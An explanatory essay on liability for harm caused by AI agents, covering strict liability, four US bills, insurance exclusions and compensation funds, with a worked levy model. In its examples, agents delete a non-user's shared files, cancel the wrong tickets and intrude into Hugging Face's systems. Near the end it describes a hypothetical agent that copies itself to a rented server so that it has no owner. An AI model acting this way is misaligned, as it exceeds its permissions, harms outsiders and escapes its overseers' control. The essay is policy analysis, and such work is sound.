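In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner who had ordered the reservoir had not been careless himself, but the English courts made him pay. American courts developed a similar rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, such an activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Many courts use an older list of six factors, including how severe the harm could be, whether the location was suitable and how much the community gains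 from the activity.

The argument for applying this rule to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is that even a careful developer may release a dangerous model, which is Weil's objection to negligence law. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, adds that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who must pay for a rogue agent's damage or how careful developers have to be. Under strict liability, courts wouldn't need to decide how careful developers have to be, but they would still have to decide who pays.

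Frontier AI fits the legal test imperfectly. Many people use AI but very few organisations train frontier models, so whether the activity counts as common usage depends on which activity the court considers. Courts have also refused to apply strict liability where ordinary care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court held that negligence law could deal with this, because careful handling would have prevented the leak. Ordinary care would also have prevented many known agent incidents, including the deletion of Nadia's files. The test concerns physical harm, so it would not help Ben recover the price of his second ticket.

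Strict liability also changes what companies do. In the file-tidying example, a 5-cent prompt prevented most of an expected loss of 20 cents per job. Suppose 4 cents of that loss remain. Under negligence law, a company that has added the prompt owes nothing for the files its agent still deletes. Under strict liability, it owes an average of 4 cents per job, so it has a reason to look for further precautions that no claimant's lawyer would have thought of. If it earns only 2 cents per job, it also has a reason to raise its price or withdraw the service.

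### Four American proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a draft bill for state legislatures to adopt. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to apply the common-law test. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover a share from the others. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, or use a contract to make a smaller company pay on its behalf.

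But the ARCH Act covers only catastrophes. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage apply to the developer's total over twelve months. If an agent cost ten thousand travellers $600 each, the total would be $6 million, far below the $1 billion threshold even if lost money counted as property damage.

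The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, covers much smaller harms, including "financial or reputational injury". A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last two don't require proof of carelessness, but the claim for a broken promise is little help to someone who doesn't use the product. The claimant needs no contract with the developer. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay instead, which addresses one of the gaps in existing law.

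This bill could help Ben because it would count his lost money as harm and create a federal claim, which the Airline Deregulation Act should not block because that act overrides only state law. Ben would still have to persuade a court that an agent that cancels the wrong seat is "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase courts mostly use for products that injure people. Marta would have a further problem if she runs her café through a company, because the section on private lawsuits mentions individuals and not businesses. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier.

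Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) explains that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue, so it is the proposal aimed most directly at people like Ben and Nadia. It is also the one most likely to change, since members of Congress release discussion drafts to invite comments.

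Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers only hacking and still requires fault. The bill, which he sponsors with Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill could help Hugging Face, but not Nadia, because Omar's agent had permission to open the shared folder.

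| | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | CLAIM Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Frontier developers | Developers; deployers in some cases | Developers | Operators and developers |
| For what harm? | Catastrophes only | Injury, property damage, distress, lost money and damaged reputation | Harm caused by their AI agents | Hacking |
| What must the claimant prove? | That the model caused the catastrophe | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | No need to prove a lack of reasonable care | Knowledge, or a failure to take reasonable precautions |
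| Can a non-user sue? | Yes | Yes, if an individual | Yes | Probably, if the hacking harmed them |
| Status | Model text for states | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Announced on 1 October 2026 |

Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the senators as announcing the last bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had introduced it. Federal bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

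Their prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, which could make the ARCH Act useless in any state that had adopted it.

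### Innovation, open models and losses too large to pay

Critics argue that these laws would slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. A developer that must pay for more of the harm its products cause will charge more, delay releases or leave risky markets to richer companies. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) also objects that the bill's findings appear to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

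The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) gives the usual reply that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies hoping for vast revenues. If the company doesn't pay for the harm, someone else bears the cost. If Nadia bears the loss of her files, she is subsidising a service that only Omar uses.

This is a good reply, but it leaves out benefits to outsiders. An agent that reports a broken streetlight helps everyone on the street, but they don't pay the developer. If developers pay for all the harm to outsiders and earn nothing from the benefits, they may offer too few useful agents. Legislators could reduce the burden on developers and still protect outsiders. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a limited immunity for developers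 that accept independent audits. Their customers could not sue them, but people outside the contract still could. Haykel also suggests a milder alternative to strict liability, under which a developer whose agent departed from recognised safety practice would have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

Developers of open-weight models have a more specific complaint, because they cannot switch their models off or see how people use them. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. The ARCH Act would still make the developer liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, even if somebody else had modified the model.

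Defenders of the ARCH Act can answer that developers should take extra care before such a release because nobody can undo it. The Act also exempts small developers, applying only to those that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, though the draft leaves that number open to change. But a smaller company could strip out a model's safeguards and owe nothing under the Act, while the original developer paid for the resulting harm. The smaller company would still be liable under other laws, but might have no money to pay.

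Losses can also be too large for anyone to pay. A developer with $5 billion of assets has no more to lose from a $100 billion catastrophe than from a $5 billion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Victims of the larger one would collect at most 5% of what they were owed.

The nuclear industry has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large American reactor carries private insurance, now $500 million, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes. This makes roughly $16 billion available, but the operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise. Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that AI developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. That would give developers the right incentive in principle, but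 a jury would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that never happened.

### What insurers will cover

Most countries require drivers to have insurance because many drivers could not pay for a serious crash themselves. A similar rule for AI agents would help if a start-up's agent caused more damage than the company was worth. But it would not remove the need to prove fault, because liability insurance pays only what the insured person legally owes. To remove that need, legislators would have to combine the rule with strict liability or require policies that pay the victim directly, as no-fault car insurance does in 12 US states.

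Insurers are already restricting cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. Verisk's broadest exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and claims such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed.

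Other insurers sell specialist cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers claims by customers and other third parties when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy would be little help to the one person in twenty harmed by a tool working at its expected 95% accuracy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and independent audits.

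If a deployer's insurance policy excludes a claim, the deployer still owes the money, but the exclusion can make it impossible to collect. Before he sues, Ben also has no way to know what the travel company's policy covers.

Insurers worry about AI partly because thousands of agents may run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing one $50,000 loss. The expected cost is $5 million a year. If the agents fail independently, the insurer will usually face between 80 and 120 claims a year, costing $4 million to $6 million, and can set its premiums to cover them. If all the losses instead come from one shared flaw with a 1% chance of appearing each year, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays $500 million in a year when the flaw appears and nothing in other years. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, and nobody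 has enough data to say where.

An insurer can still improve safety by charging less for an agent that asks before it deletes shared files, or by refusing to cover one that doesn't. Police can check a car's number plate against a list of insured vehicles. Agents have no equivalent, but an airline could demand proof of insurance before it let an agent cancel tickets.

### Compensation funds

Of these arrangements, only a fund could pay the victim of an unidentified agent. Haykel proposes that a fund for AI agents publish a schedule of the harms it covers and what it pays for each. A claimant would have to show that a harm on the schedule occurred, but would not have to work out whether the developer, deployer or user was at fault.

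Haykel also sets out the difficulties. Nobody has the claims data needed to set contributions, and agents can cause many more kinds of loss than cars or vaccines. If joining is voluntary, companies with safe agents may stay out to avoid paying for other companies' mistakes. Companies that join may spend less on safety because the fund covers their failures. Haykel suggests collecting incident reports and starting with a small pilot, such as one for unauthorised payments by financial agents. But many victims of such payments would be the agent's own users, so a pilot meant for non-users should cover something like bookings or complaints to public bodies.

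The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that party, which is one way to keep companies careful. A similar fund for harm caused by AI agents could pay Ben for his ticket within weeks and then seek the money from the travel company, with far more time and expertise than he has.

### What drivers pay for hit-and-run victims

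The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), set up in 1946, pays people injured by drivers who are uninsured or can't be traced. Every motor insurer must belong to it and contribute. These drivers injure more than 26,000 people a year, and the scheme costs insurers several hundred million pounds annually, which they pass on to their customers. With about 40 million vehicles on British roads, every £400 million adds about £10 per vehicle.

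The MIB looks like a close model for unidentified agents because it compensates victims of untraced drivers. It takes the place of the missing defendant, but the victim must still establish the rest of the claim, including that the driver was probably at fault. It also doesn't generally pay for property damage in these cases unless someone suffered a significant injury in the same accident. European law allowed this restriction because of the risk of fraud, since people could damage their own cars and blame an untraced driver. Most known harm from AI agents involves money, data or reputation, so an equivalent scheme with this restriction would exclude most of the people it was meant to help.

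Investigations take time too. An unidentified driver injured Samuel Evans in December 1991, and he did not receive the MIB's award until 1996. He took his complaint about the scheme as far as the EU's Court of Justice. A single case from 30 years ago is little evidence of the usual wait today, but it shows that a fund does not guarantee quick payment.

### What a no-fault programme does with disputed causes

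The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program began in 1988, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the vaccine market. A tax on each dose pays for the programme, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that a vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. If their injury is listed in an official table and occurred within the time the table specifies, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise they must prove that it did.

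By early 2025 people had filed roughly 28,700 claims. The programme had decided about 25,000 and compensated about 12,000 of those, or 48%. Haykel puts total compensation at over $4 billion, but the government's count had passed $5 billion by then. At $5 billion, the average is a little over $400,000 per successful claim. The programme usually pays claimants' reasonable legal costs even if they lose, which makes it easier for them to find a lawyer.

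The law set a target of 240 days for a decision. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that claims filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years to resolve. Thousands of unsuccessful claims about autism raised that average, and newer claims were moving faster. But the programme has only eight officials, called special masters, to decide cases. Congress also has not raised the $250,000 limit on payments for pain and suffering since 1986.

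The long delays arose largely because claimants and the government argued about what had caused the injuries, rather than who was at fault. In vaccine cases, both sides can at least use medical studies of large populations. A fund for AI agents would have only computer logs, which would often belong to someone else.

The programme also protects manufacturers. Injured people must generally go through it before they sue, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the law bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. Society has a strong interest in keeping vaccine makers in business, and regulators check vaccines before they go on sale. Most AI agents undergo no such check, so if a fund replaced lawsuits against known deployers, those deployers would lose one of their few incentives to be careful.

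### A levy for unidentified agents

Suppose a government creates a fund for non-users harmed by agents that nobody can identify. Deployers pay a levy for each action their agents take in the outside world, such as making a booking or submitting a form. The following numbers are invented, because nobody has collected real ones:

- Registered deployers' agents take 10 billion of these actions a year.
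- The fund pays one claim for every million of those actions, or 10,000 claims a year.
- The average award is $2,000.
- Examining a claim costs $300, and half of all claims succeed, so the fund spends $600 on examination for every claim it pays.

The levy per million actions is then

L = r × (a + h ÷ s),

where r is the number of paid claims per million actions, a the average award, h the cost of examining a claim and s the share of claims that succeed. This gives 1 × ($2,000 + $600) = $2,600, or about a quarter of a cent per action. The fund would need $26 million a year. The table shows the levy per million actions for other claim rates and awards.

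| Paid claims per million actions | Average award $500 | Average award $2,000 | Average award $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $110 | $260 | $1,060 |
| 1 | $1,100 | $2,600 | $10,600 |
| 10 | $11,000 | $26,000 | $106,000 |

The levy rises in direct proportion to the claim rate. It rises less steeply with the average award, because examining a claim costs the same whatever the claim is worth. With $500 awards, the fund spends more on examination than on compensation. It could save money by examining claims together when one failure affects many people. Refusing very small claims would also save money, but it would exclude many of the losses that people can't afford to pursue in court.

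The highest levy in the table is almost a thousand times the lowest. Deployers would hardly notice the lowest, but the highest is more than 10 cents per action, which could make a cheap service unprofitable. A government without better data would be wise to start with a narrow list of losses and a cap on each award, then adjust the levy every year. It would also have to make deployers register. If the deployers behind half of the 10 billion actions avoided the levy and claims stayed the same, the rest would pay $5,200 per million actions.

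Even a well-run levy is unfair in one respect, because honest deployers pay for agents whose operators are hiding, just as insured drivers pay for hit-and-run victims. The levy is easier to justify if the operators of most unidentified agents are careless members of the same industry and not criminals, but nobody knows which is true. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, so it no longer has an owner. No one has documented such an agent, but if one existed, only a fund could compensate the people it harmed. By contrast, California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

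### Fraud and proof that an agent did it

A loss blamed on an unknown agent would be easier to stage than a car crash. Ana could cancel Ben's seat through a disguised connection, let him claim for the new ticket and split the money with him. If people filed another 10,000 false claims a year and the fund caught nine out of ten, it would spend $3 million examining them and pay out $2 million by mistake. That would raise the levy from $2,600 to $3,100 per million actions. Stricter checks would catch more cheats but also delay honest claimants and reject some of them.

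An honest claimant may also struggle to prove that an agent was involved. Ben can get the airline's record of the cancellation, but a request from an agent can look exactly like one from a person or an ordinary script. Unlike a car crash, which leaves paint, broken glass and witnesses, a false complaint may contain no evidence that an agent wrote it rather than a spiteful neighbour.

The fund could adopt a table of presumptions like the vaccine programme's. For example, it could presume that an agent was responsible if an account made hundreds of bookings in a minute and adapted its messages to the replies. But that test could wrongly include a clever script, and it would miss a real agent that made a single slow cancellation. Alternatively, the fund could cover every unauthorised automated request, whether or not AI was involved. That would spare Ben a technical argument he can't win, but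 it would make AI deployers pay for a lot of ordinary online fraud, so other online businesses would have to contribute as well.

Better records would reduce the problem. If responsible deployers gave each action an identifier, the fund could send many claims straight to the company concerned and recover the money the fund had already paid. Airlines and public bodies could also keep the technical details of each request long enough for a claimant to obtain them. The fund could ask for those details itself so that Ben didn't have to.
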